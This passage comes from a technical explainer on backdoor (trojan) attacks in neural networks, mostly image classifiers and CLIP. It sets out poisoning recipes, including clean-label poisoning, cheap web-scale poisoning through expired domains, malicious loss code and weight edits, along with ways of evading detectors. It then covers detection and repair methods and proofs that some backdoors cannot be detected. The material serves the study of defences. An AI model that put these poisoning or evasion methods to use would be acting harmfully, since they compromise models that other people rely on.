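With α = 0.2, a colour value of 120 under a white part of the pattern becomes 0.2 × 255 + 0.8 × 120 = 147. With α = 0.02, it becomes about 123, and no value in the picture can change by more than about 5 on the 0–255 scale, which is less than the 8/255 limit common for adversarial examples.

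The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training pictures, where someone might look for it, and a stronger one when triggering the trojan. Chen and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition network with about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. They added 115 training pictures blended with random noise at a strength of α = 0.2, all labelled as one target person. The trigger then worked on 53.74% of pictures at α = 0.2 and 97.43% at α = 0.5. Accuracy on clean pictures was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without the added pictures. When they instead used 115 pictures blended with a Hello Kitty cartoon at α = 0.02, the trigger worked on 83.00% of pictures at α = 0.2.

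The 115 pictures are about 0.02% of the training set, but an average person in the collection had fewer than 500 pictures, so the poison would make up about a fifth of the pictures with that person's name. Someone who looked through that person's pictures would have a much better chance of finding it than the overall percentage suggests.

Chen and colleagues also used glasses as a trigger, which an attacker could wear. With digitally added purple sunglasses, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time after 57 poisoned pictures. Real glasses were less reliable. The researchers photographed five people wearing them, poisoned the training set with photographs of four and tested on the fifth. With real sunglasses, the attack worked in every photograph of two of the people after 40 poisoned pictures, but for the others it still failed in some photographs after 200. Glasses other than the chosen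 ones never triggered the trojan.

A trigger can also be a warp, which moves what is already in the picture rather than blending something in. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) places a grid of 4 by 4 points over the picture, shifts each point by a small random amount, and smoothly stretches the pixels in between to match. The attacker picks the shifts once and uses the same warp on every picture.

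Poisoning the data with warped pictures alone gave a high attack success rate, but the networks learned to detect small pixel-level side effects of the warping rather than the warp itself, which made the trojan easier to find. Nguyen and Tran then applied the chosen warp to 10% of the training pictures and gave them the target label. They warped another 20% in other random ways and kept their correct labels, so the network could separate the two groups only by learning the particular warp. On CIFAR-10, the network had 94.15% clean accuracy and a 99.55% attack success rate, and it correctly classified 93.55% of pictures with a different warp.

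People who inspected a mixture of clean and altered pictures mistook 38.6% of the warped ones for clean, compared with 1.4% to 8.7% for older triggers. They still caught most of the warped pictures, so the test does not quite support the paper's description of the warp as imperceptible even to sharp-eyed people.

Each of these triggers is the same for every picture, so a defender who recovers it from one picture can look for it in others. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, had already tried to prevent this by training a second network to produce a different trigger for each picture. They trained the classifier to ignore a trigger made for one picture when it appeared on another. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) aims for triggers that are also invisible. But the attacker needs a computer to generate such a trigger for each new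 picture, so nobody could share it as a sticker or a pair of glasses.

### Poisoning with correct labels

A picture of a truck labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks it, however faint the trigger. Turner and colleagues asked whether an attacker could poison a data set without using any false labels, an approach called clean-label poisoning.

Stamping the trigger only on real birds hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped 1,250 of the 5,000 training pictures in a class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognise the birds from their shape and feathers, so learning the trigger does little to reduce its training error.

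The cross-entropy gradient given earlier implies that a training picture pushes up its label's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the label's softmax value. If the network recognises a bird with p = 0.99, the push is 0.01. If the bird is hard to recognise and p is 0.1, the push is 0.9, 90 times as strong, and part of it goes into other features of the picture that could predict "bird".

Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds hard to recognise before stamping them.

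1. Take a picture from the target class.
2. Use PGD on a separate network to find a perturbation that raises the loss for the correct label.
3. Stamp the trigger on the altered picture and keep its correct label.

In their main tests, the perturbation had an ℓ2 length of up to 300 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 1.18 on the 0-to-1 scale. This is more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, but every altered picture they inspected still matched its label. With only 75 such pictures, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes.

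They also checked that the network was relying on the trigger. Its loss on the poisoned pictures was low throughout training, but when they removed the trigger from the same pictures, the loss was high, because the network had never learned to recognise the birds themselves.

Making the pictures hard to recognise is not enough by itself. Turner and colleagues also tried blending each picture partway towards another class with an image generator, but this worked less well than PGD. They suggest that the blended pictures were blurry, with few clear features of any class, so the network could classify them with only a weak link between trigger and label. PGD adds features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to override them. The attacker needs such a link later, when the trigger has to override the features of a real truck. The results of adding random noise fit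 this explanation, since a little noise usually helped the attack and a lot made it fail.

Many training programs flip and crop pictures at random, which can move or remove a trigger in one corner, so Turner and colleagues put the trigger in all four corners. They also made it fainter, changing the colour values by only 16 steps. This version needed about 300 pictures, or 0.6% of the training set. When the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, using a full-strength trigger on the trained model raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

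The method requires a suitable network to compute the perturbations. *Checkerboard* (2026) instead uses a fixed trigger calculated from a formula, without a surrogate model or optimisation. According to the paper, this attack consistently outperforms earlier clean-label attacks whose changes stay within a norm limit. If that result is confirmed, an attacker could do clean-label poisoning with much less knowledge and computation than Turner and colleagues needed.

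### Getting pictures into a real training set

In these experiments, the researchers edited the training set themselves. A real attacker needs some way to get pictures into it. Chen and colleagues imagine an insider on a company's data team, who could add a few dozen pictures unnoticed. If a model is trained on pictures from the web, an outsider may be able to add them.

The largest public collections of pictures are lists of web addresses with captions. People download the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was made. By then, some of the domain names have expired and are for sale. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures, for 60 dollars. The researchers did not serve any harmful pictures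 to people who downloaded the data.

CLIP and similar models learn from captions instead of labels, so the attacker adds pictures that contain the trigger, paired with captions that mention the target. The model learns to match any picture containing the trigger with those captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted a trojan this way with 300 pictures in a data set of three million, or 0.01%. They needed as few as three poisoned pictures to make the model misclassify one particular picture that had no trigger.

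Together, the two papers suggest that poisoning a web-scale model is cheap, but their methods do not fully combine into one attack. Someone who buys an expired domain controls its pictures but not their captions, which are already in the dataset's list. The attacker would have to find domains whose captions mention the target, and those may cost more than the cheapest ones. But the attacker might not need to control a full 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is more than 100 times the number of pictures that Carlini and Terzis used.

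The publisher of a list can prevent this attack by including a checksum of each picture, so that a downloader can reject any that have changed. This also rejects pictures that a website has resized for harmless reasons, and it doesn't catch pictures that were already poisoned when the publisher made the list. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the American government's TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

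### Changing the training code

Malicious code in a training program can plant a trojan even when the data set is clean. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted trojans by changing only the part of the program that calculates the loss for each batch of pictures.

1. Calculate the normal loss.
2. Stamp the trigger on copies of the pictures and give them the target label.
3. Calculate the loss on the copies.
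4. Return a weighted sum of the two losses to the rest of the program.

The program then updates the weights as usual. The poisoned pictures exist only in memory during training, so someone inspecting the data would not find them.

The attacker never sees the data or the finished model, so cannot adjust the weighting by trial and error. If the second loss has too little weight, the network does not learn the trojan, and if it has too much, clean accuracy drops. The code therefore calculates the weighting during training, choosing the two positive weights, adding up to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

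For example, suppose the gradient of the normal loss is (1, 0) and that of the trojan loss is (0, 3). Their shortest weighted combination is (0.9, 0.3), with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A small step against this combined gradient lowers both losses at the same rate, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.3 × 3. With equal weights, the trojan loss would fall nine times as fast as the normal one.

A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet with this code had the same clean accuracy as one trained without it, 65.3%, but it output "hen" 99% of the time when an image contained a certain nine-pixel pattern. In tests that started from an already trained network, a single pixel or a toy placed in the scene also triggered the backdoor 99% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. A more worrying network counted the faces in a photograph, but when one pixel was off, it reported which of four chosen people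 was present and was right 62% of the time.

The attacker needs to know roughly what kind of pictures the victim will use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a white pixel would be useless as a trigger in photographs of the Arctic. The code is also visible to anyone who reads it, and it slows training and uses more memory. But large machine-learning projects include code from many contributors, and the tests in three popular projects checked only that the loss had the right shape, not that its value was correct.

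### Editing the weights

An attacker who can change a finished model does not need to train it at all. The last layer of a typical classifier takes a list of features f(x) and computes the score of each class i as wᵢ·f(x) + bᵢ. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, treat a trigger as something that shifts the features by an amount δ. The target t then beats another class j if

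(wₜ − wⱼ)·f(x) + (wₜ − wⱼ)·δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0

For clean pictures δ is zero, so the attacker can raise the middle term without affecting them if the trigger activates features that ordinary pictures rarely activate. Suppose a trigger raises one such feature from 0 to 5, and "cat" leads "ship" by 8 points on a picture of a cat. If the attacker increases the weight from that feature to "ship" by 2, the trigger adds 10 points to "ship", which now wins by 2. The scores of a clean picture do not change, because the feature is still 0. Raising the constant bₜ would also favour "ship", but it would do so on clean pictures too.

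Such edits can be fast. Yu and colleagues cite an attack that plants a trojan in a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds without using any data. An attacker who releases a corrupted copy of a public model needs only the model's file. An attacker can also edit a model while it is running, by disturbing the computer's memory until individual bits flip. In a model that stores its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, flipping the highest bit of a weight of 5 turns it into −123, so a few well-chosen flips can greatly change the model's behavior. Flipping bits this way requires access to the machine, or at least to a program running on it.

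### Building the trigger into the design

A network's architecture is the list of operations it performs, as opposed to the weights it learns. An attacker can hide a trigger detector among those operations. For example, the detector could compare nine pixels with a black-and-white pattern, rate each match from 0 to 1, and multiply the nine ratings. A perfect match gives 1, but if each pixel matches only halfway, the product is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. The network could then add 1,000 times this product to the score of one class. A perfect match would add 1,000 points, enough to overwhelm the other scores, while the halfway match would add only about 2.

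The detector has no weights, so training cannot remove it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues, who introduced trojans of this kind in 2022, reported that they could survive retraining from scratch. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) objects that a fixed trigger needs a detector designed by hand, and that Bober-Irizar's method also relied on poisoned data to activate the trojan. Its own method uses a generator to create a separate trigger for each picture. A crude detector like the one above would also look strange to a careful programmer, but a user who just runs the published code might never open the file that contains it.

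### What survives fine-tuning

Many users fine-tune a downloaded network on their own pictures before deploying it. To test whether a trojan would survive this, Gu and colleagues retrained their American traffic-sign network to recognise five kinds of Swedish signs. They replaced the last three layers, trained the new ones on clean Swedish pictures and left the earlier layers unchanged.

The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network without the trojan, treated the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so most of the drop came from the trojan. But the trojan had become weaker and less precise. The new layers had never learned to connect the trigger with "speed limit", so the trigger caused more errors, but the attacker could not choose the resulting label.

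Gu and colleagues strengthened the effect by editing the American network's weights before releasing it. They multiplied the input weights of the groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger by 20. After retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. A larger factor reduced both further.

This test somewhat favored the attacker, because the user kept all the layers that detect the trigger. Fine-tuning every layer could weaken the trojan more. Edits to the last layer should be the easiest to lose, since a user with different classes has to replace that layer.

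Fine-tuning on poisoned data can also plant a trojan in a clean network. Chen and colleagues took a face-recognition network that others had trained on clean data and retrained only its last layer on poisoned pictures. The Hello Kitty trigger became harder to plant, needing 1,154 pictures for a success rate of 92.70%, but the random-noise trigger became much easier, needing only 11 pictures for 99.86%.

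The table compares the routes. Some entries on fine-tuning are inferences from how the attacks work, because few of the experiments tested fine-tuning.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What an inspector could notice | After fine-tuning on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures with wrong labels | A few dozen or more training pictures | Wrong labels, and the trigger if it is visible | Partly survives if the early layers stay fixed |
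| Poisoned pictures with correct labels | The same, and usually a separate network | Slightly distorted pictures, and perhaps the trigger | Probably similar |
| Control of training, as in WaNet | The whole training process | Only the finished model | Probably similar |
| Loss calculation | One part of the training code | The code, and slower training | Returns if the user fine-tunes with the same code |
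| Edited weights | The model file, or the memory of the machine running it | A difference from the original file, if there is one | Probably lost if the edited layer is replaced |
| Architecture | The code that defines the network | An unexplained operation in the code | Survives as long as the user keeps the design |

Gao and colleagues add collaborative learning, in which many participants train one shared model and any of them can send in a harmful update. They consider attacks on code the most far-reaching, because the attacker needs no access to the data or the model, and one compromised popular library could affect a great many users. Code is also the easiest of these targets to check, at least in principle, because a reviewer can read a loss function line by line but cannot read millions of weights.

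## Finding and removing trojans

A defender can look for signs of a trojan in the training pictures, in the finished model, or in the pictures that people submit to the model in use. The choice depends mostly on what the defender has access to. A company that trains its own classifier can inspect the data, but a company that buys or downloads one often has only the weights and a few test pictures. The second company has to judge the model without knowing what the trigger looks like, which class the attacker wants, or whether there is an attacker.

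### Filtering the training data

A network recognises a stamped truck labelled "bird" by its trigger, so the truck tends to produce different features from a real bird in the network's later layers. Spectral signatures, a method Tran, Li and Mądry introduced in 2018, looks for this difference.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record the features of every training picture with that label and subtract their average.
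3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose 900 real birds and 100 stamped trucks have the label "bird". Within each group the features have a variance of 1 in every direction, but the trucks lie 10 units away from the birds in one direction. The total variance in that direction is 10, so the method picks it. The average of all 1,000 images lies 1 unit from the centre of the birds and 9 units from the centre of the trucks, so a bird scores about 2 on average and a truck about 82.

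Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed in the same year, sorts the pictures with each label into two groups by similarity of features. A clean class usually splits fairly evenly, while a poisoned one tends to split into a large group of real examples and a small group of stamped ones.

Both methods fail if triggered and clean pictures have similar features. Yu and colleagues cite attacks designed to produce this overlap, and found it in some of the trojaned CIFAR-10 networks they examined. Data filters also cannot detect a trojan planted outside the stored data, such as by malicious training code or by editing the weights.

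### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, examines a finished model by trigger inversion. For each class t, it searches for the smallest pattern that sends all pictures to t:

minimise over m and p the average, over x, of J(θ, (1 − m)·x + m·p, t) + λ‖m‖₁

Here p is a pattern of colours and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The pattern replaces the original picture where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. The first term rewards patterns that produce the label t, and the second penalises large masks. The program adjusts λ during the search to keep the mask small while the pattern still produces t on nearly every picture.

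Making a clean network classify every cat, truck and ship as "bird" should require covering much of each picture. If someone has planted a trojan with the target "bird", a patch about the size of the trigger is enough. The defender therefore compares the mask sizes of all the classes and looks for an unusually small one.

Suppose the ten mask sizes are 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110, 112 and 20. The median is 101. The distances from the median are 11, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9, 11 and 81, and the median of these distances is 6.5. Multiplying by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve, gives about 9.6. The last class's mask is 81 below the median, so its score is 81/9.6, or about 8.4. Neural Cleanse flags small masks that score above 2, so it reports a trojan with the last class as the target. The next smallest mask, 90, scores only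 1.1.

The medians matter because an extreme value hardly affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the mask of 20 would lower the mean to 94 and raise the standard deviation to about 25.5, so its score would drop to 2.9.

### Triggers that inversion misses

The search assumes that the trigger is a compact patch, that it works on every picture, and that it leads to one class or at most a few, but any of these assumptions can be false.

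- A trigger may cover the whole picture, as a faint blended pattern, a warp or a colour filter does. The mask then has to be large, even for the target class.
- A trigger may work only on one source class. A pattern that must convert every class will not match it, so the defender has to search each pair of classes separately. That means 90 searches for ten classes and 62,250 for 250.
- A trigger may differ from picture to picture, so no single pattern reproduces it.
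- A trojan may have many targets. If five classes had masks of 20 and five had masks of 100, the median would be 60 and no class would score above 0.7.

A clean network can also have a small mask for some class, which causes false alarms. An attacker can interfere with the search, too. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a way of training a trojan so that gradient-based methods have trouble finding the trigger.

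Later methods relax some of these assumptions. FeatureRE looks for a shift in the network's features instead of a patch in the picture, with a reported detection accuracy of 93% on attacks that included BadNets and WaNet. UNICORN also searches for a transformation of the picture, such as a change to its frequencies, that reduces the trigger to a simple substitution. TopoTrigger favours patterns made of few connected pieces and collects several different candidates, in case the first is an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

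Neural Cleanse is also slow. According to Yu and colleagues, it needs more than eight days to scan a model with 250 classes. K-Arm saves time by working on one class at a time and favouring classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It still sometimes picks other classes, because the true target's mask may shrink slowly at first. In one TrojAI model, the target's mask remained larger than many others until the fifth round of the search. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS.

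### Reading the weights

Weight analysis searches a model's weights for traces of a trojan, usually without running the model on any pictures. The last layer is a natural place to start. By the cross-entropy gradient given earlier, a training step on a triggered picture with features f adds a positive multiple of f to the target class's weights. Each class's own pictures add to its weights in this way, but triggered pictures of other classes also add to the target's. In many networks the features are never negative, so the target's weights can end up with an unusually large sum.

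One TrojAI team tested for this with Dixon's Q, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. Suppose the sums of the weights for nine classes range from 3.0 to 3.9, and the sum for the tenth is 7.0. Q is then 3.1/4.0, or about 0.78. For ten values, a Q above about 0.47 indicates an outlier at the 95% level.

A large sum is not a reliable sign on its own. Yu and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 trojaned with a blended trigger. Its target class had ordinary weights on average but the largest added constant of any class. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures of each class's weights and constant, then compares the pattern of scores with the one typical of clean models. It needs no images and runs on an ordinary processor.

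Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, test how the last part of the network behaves instead of measuring its weights. Their detector, HTell, skips the layers that process the picture and feeds lists of random numbers into the layers that choose the label. A trojan tends to enlarge the region of feature space that leads to the target class, so the network gives more of the random lists that label. With ten classes, an even split of 1,000 random lists would be 100 per class, so if the network labelled 600 of them "bird", "bird" would be a likely target.

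| Detector | Trojaned models flagged, % | Clean models flagged, % | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner | 97.17 | 0.95 | About 1 ms |
| HTell | 99.03 | 2.11 | 12.69 ms |

DFBScanner's test included over 5,000 trojaned models with 20 types of trigger and 12 network designs. HTell's test included over 6,000 trojaned models with 21 types of attack and 14 designs, but only a little over 700 clean models, so its false-alarm rate is based on roughly 15 wrongly flagged models. Largely the same researchers built both detectors and both collections of test models, so an independent test could give worse results.

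Most alarms would also be false if trojans were rare. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models and 100 of them have trojans. At the reported rates, DFBScanner would flag 97 of the 100, along with about 950 clean models, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. DFBScanner could still be useful as a first filter before a slower method. Reese and colleagues suggest this combination because trigger inversion can produce the trigger as evidence, while weight analysis gives only a score.

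An attacker who knows about the filter can adapt to it. For example, one who controls training could add a penalty that keeps the target class's final-layer weights close to those of other classes. Reese and colleagues list this kind of evasion as a general weakness of weight analysis.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, separated the people who built the detectors from the people who tested them. NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models in all, about half with trojans. For each round they released some models for research teams to study and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran each one on the secret models in a virtual machine with no network connection, so nobody on a team could look at a suspicious model and help the detector decide.

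In the early image rounds, each picture showed an object such as a traffic sign in front of a street scene, and the usual trigger was a coloured polygon. Other triggers changed the colour of the whole picture, like an Instagram filter. A model could contain up to four triggers, and some worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. The testers also trained these models on correctly labelled decoys, such as the right polygon on the wrong class, so the models had to learn the exact condition instead of treating any polygon as a trigger.

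They also made the models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that a detector would not flag an ordinary error as a trojan. False alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme, and many came from ordinary misclassifications.

The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 99% chance of having a trojan produces a loss of 4.6, compared with 2.3 for a 90% chance, though the verdict is the same. Teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities, so the programme switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

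### Overfitting to the test

A detector can overfit just as a classifier can. The image-classification round of September 2022 had only 288 public models, and each model had far more than 288 weights. A detector that takes all those weights as input can easily find a combination that separates the clean models from the trojaned ones by coincidence. To check for this, NIST ran submitted detectors on both the public and the secret models and compared the results.

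Teams could also overfit to the secret models, because they could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see its score. That round had 216 secret test models, so if a team submitted 100 detectors that guessed at random, the best would probably get about 58% right. To check for overfitting, the testers kept another 216 models and ran detectors on them only when they chose to. Later rounds released fewer public models, in some cases just one clean and one trojaned, to encourage methods that did not depend on many examples.

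A trojan detector's success can depend heavily on how the test models were made. One linear weight detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on the September 2022 image models, where the best other entry reached 0.96. On two rounds of object-detection models, it scored 0.96 and then 0.52, which is barely better than guessing, but another detector scored 0.93 in the second round.

Part of the explanation is that a network's neurons have no fixed order. If two neurons in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network computes the same outputs but its list of weights changes. Networks fine-tuned from the same public model mostly keep their neurons in the same places, so a detector can compare them weight by weight, but it cannot do this for networks trained from different random starting points. The linear detector's developers tried sorting the weights by size to make such networks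 comparable. The table gives the AUC with and without sorting. The first three rows are from TrojAI, and the others are from a 2022 competition whose networks all started from random weights.

| Network and data | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
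| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vision transformer, German road signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Sorting helped with most of the networks that started from random weights, but it hurt with the TrojAI networks because it discards each weight's position. A defender therefore needs to know something about how a suspect model was trained before choosing a detector.

### Why large models are harder

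Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even when the data and type of trigger stayed the same. A large model can spread a trojan over many weights. Suppose the trigger has to add 10 points to the target class's score and acts through features that each have a value of 1. With ten such features, each weight has to rise by 1, which would stand out. With 1,000 features, each weight only has to rise by 0.01, which ordinary variation between weights could easily hide.

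Spare capacity matters as well as size. A large network with an easy task has many weights it hardly uses, which a trojan can use instead. If the main task uses nearly all the weights, a trojan is more likely to disturb them visibly.

The detector also has more measurements to consider in a large model but usually fewer examples to learn from, because large models are expensive to make. These causes are hard to separate, and the network's design also affects detection. Reese and colleagues suggest, for instance, that trojans may be easier to detect in ResNets than in VGG networks.

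They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. It measures what a model does, so it can work even when no individual weight looks unusual. Model size is less of a problem for DFBScanner and HTell because they examine only the end of the network, which is small even in many large image classifiers. This helps only if the trojan leaves a detectable trace there.

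### Catching triggered pictures in use

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a trojan can still check the pictures it receives for triggers. STRIP, an early method, blends each picture with many unrelated ones and checks how the model labels the blends. Blends of a truck picture without a trigger get a variety of labels, but if the picture contains a strong trigger, nearly all the blends get the attacker's label, "bird". Other methods brighten the picture by multiplying its pixel values and check whether the label changes, or look for a small region that determines the label.

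This approach has an advantage over inspecting the model, because the defender has a picture containing the real trigger. But according to Yu and colleagues, such methods often confuse triggers with a model's ordinary uncertainty. A trigger that works only on trucks may also stop working when the blending hides the truck, so STRIP would miss it. Running the model on 100 blends takes about 100 times as much computation as classifying the picture once, and a false alarm means rejecting a legitimate picture.

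### Pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning

Once a defender suspects a trojan, the safest response is to discard the model and train a new one on trusted data. If that is too expensive, the defender can try to repair the original model.

Fine-tuning on clean pictures may do little by itself to remove a trojan. If a neuron responds only to the trigger, its output on clean pictures is zero. The gradient for a weight leading out of that neuron is proportional to this output, so it is also zero, and training on clean pictures does not change the weight. Pruning can remove such neurons. The defender runs clean pictures through the network and deletes the least active neurons. But an attacker who expects pruning can make the trojan use the same neurons as ordinary classification, so that deleting them would reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

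Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, first removes the neurons that are inactive on clean pictures and then fine-tunes the rest on clean pictures. If the trojan shares neurons with the main task, those neurons are active during fine-tuning, so their weights can change.

A defender who knows the trigger or has reconstructed it can also use unlearning. The defender stamps the trigger on clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains the network on them. The network then learns to ignore the trigger.

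TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before)

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 98% to 20% and clean accuracy from 90% to 87%, its fidelity is 0.796 × 0.967, or about 0.77. The score credits a repair for weakening the known trigger and penalises it for damaging the model. A clean model can only lose from an unnecessary repair. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing is left.

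### Other triggers after the known one fails

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that a repair can disable the known trigger but leave the trojan in place. They say that training on poisoned pictures creates a region in the network's feature space that leads to the target label. The original trigger is one way into that region, but other changes to a picture could also reach it.

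To look for these alternatives, they measured the average difference between a network's features for triggered and clean pictures, which gives a direction d. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets trojan, they moved the features of clean pictures along d. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. They then used a form of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget to find, for each picture, a perturbation that maximises

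−J(θ, x′, t) + β(φ(x′)·d)

where φ(x′) is the list of features and β sets how strongly the attack favours the direction d.

They ran it on networks repaired with BAN or NAD. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, because disturbed trojan neurons tend to shift predictions towards the target label. NAD trains the network to focus on the same parts of a picture as a clean network does. The table shows the percentage of the time each trigger produced the target label on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

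| Trojan | Original trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blended pattern | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Guessing among ten classes would give about 10%, so both repairs nearly disabled most of the original triggers. Unlearning had similar results, except on the input-aware trojan. The researchers also tried unlearning the alternatives. On CIFAR-10, the attack still worked more than 95% of the time afterwards for three of the four kinds of trojan.

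These results are weaker evidence for a surviving trojan than they seem, because ordinary networks have adversarial examples towards almost any label. In Nakkiran's tests, described earlier, targeted PGD at 8/255 fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 99.6% of the time. Abad and colleagues do not report testing their attack on clean networks, so some or all of its success could come from ordinary adversarial examples. Alignment with d does not prove that the trojan survived either, since any change that makes the target label more likely may move the features in a similar direction.

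Their results from attacking trojaned networks with untargeted PGD also raise doubts. The trojan's target class was among the labels these attacks produced least often, so the trojan had not made that class especially easy to reach from most pictures.

Their perturbations also differ from a trigger in that the attacker has to compute a new one for each picture, using the repaired network's weights. A single pattern that worked on most pictures in a repaired network, but not in a clean one, would be much stronger evidence. Abad and colleagues leave the search for universal patterns to future work. Their experiments do establish that a low success rate for the original trigger is not enough to show that a network is safe.

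### Trojans that no efficient test can find

The detectors described so far look for signs that known attacks leave behind. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some trojans leave no sign that any practical test could find. In its setting, a customer pays an untrusted company to train a two-label classifier. The company returns the classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it flip the label of any input by changing the input slightly.

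Undetectability has two definitions, which differ in what the customer may inspect. A trojan is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the trojaned classifier from an honest one by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even with the complete list of weights. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

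The black-box result uses digital signatures, which normally prove who sent a message. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a reasonable time. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. For a picture, the signature could be stored in the last bits of a few hundred colour values, with the rest of the picture as the message. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the normal label.

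Changing the last bit of a colour value moves it by only one step in 255, so the altered picture looks the same. An ordinary picture has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so a customer could run tests for years without finding one. Seeing many triggered pictures does not help either, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Someone who read the network's code could notice the checker but could not work out how to activate it.

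The white-box results have no visible checker, but they apply to much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer, whose output is the sign of

the sum over i of wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The company draws the lists gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. Adding one half to the number inside the inner brackets reverses the sign of a cosine, since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz). The dishonest company therefore draws the gᵢ from a special distribution, for which adding one secret list of numbers to x shifts each of these numbers by about a half. This reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore of the output. Telling the special distribution from the honest one would require solving a problem about lattices (grids of points) that cryptographers believe is hard.

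| | Signature trojan | Cosine network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can see | Only the outputs | All the weights and the training data | All the weights |
| Models it applies to | Any classifier | One hidden layer with random weights | One hidden layer with random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard | The planted clique problem is hard |
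| Can an observer copy the trigger? | No | Yes | Yes |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. Both white-box trojans use the same secret change for every input, so anyone who has one picture with and without the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key.

The theorems are consistent with the high detection rates of TrojAI's entrants and DFBScanner, which dealt with other attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues expect most trojans planted by data poisoning to be detectable with white-box access. Their white-box proofs also do not cover a ResNet, in which training adjusts every layer. But unless the cryptographic assumptions are false, the theorems rule out a detector that works on every model an attacker could build.

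The result also limits proofs of robustness. Suppose an honest training method always produced robust networks, and an efficient program could prove that each one was robust. The program would fail on a trojaned version, because every input to that network has an adversarial example, and the failure would reveal the trojan. So if the trojan is undetectable, no such program can exist for that kind of network.

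### Defending without detecting

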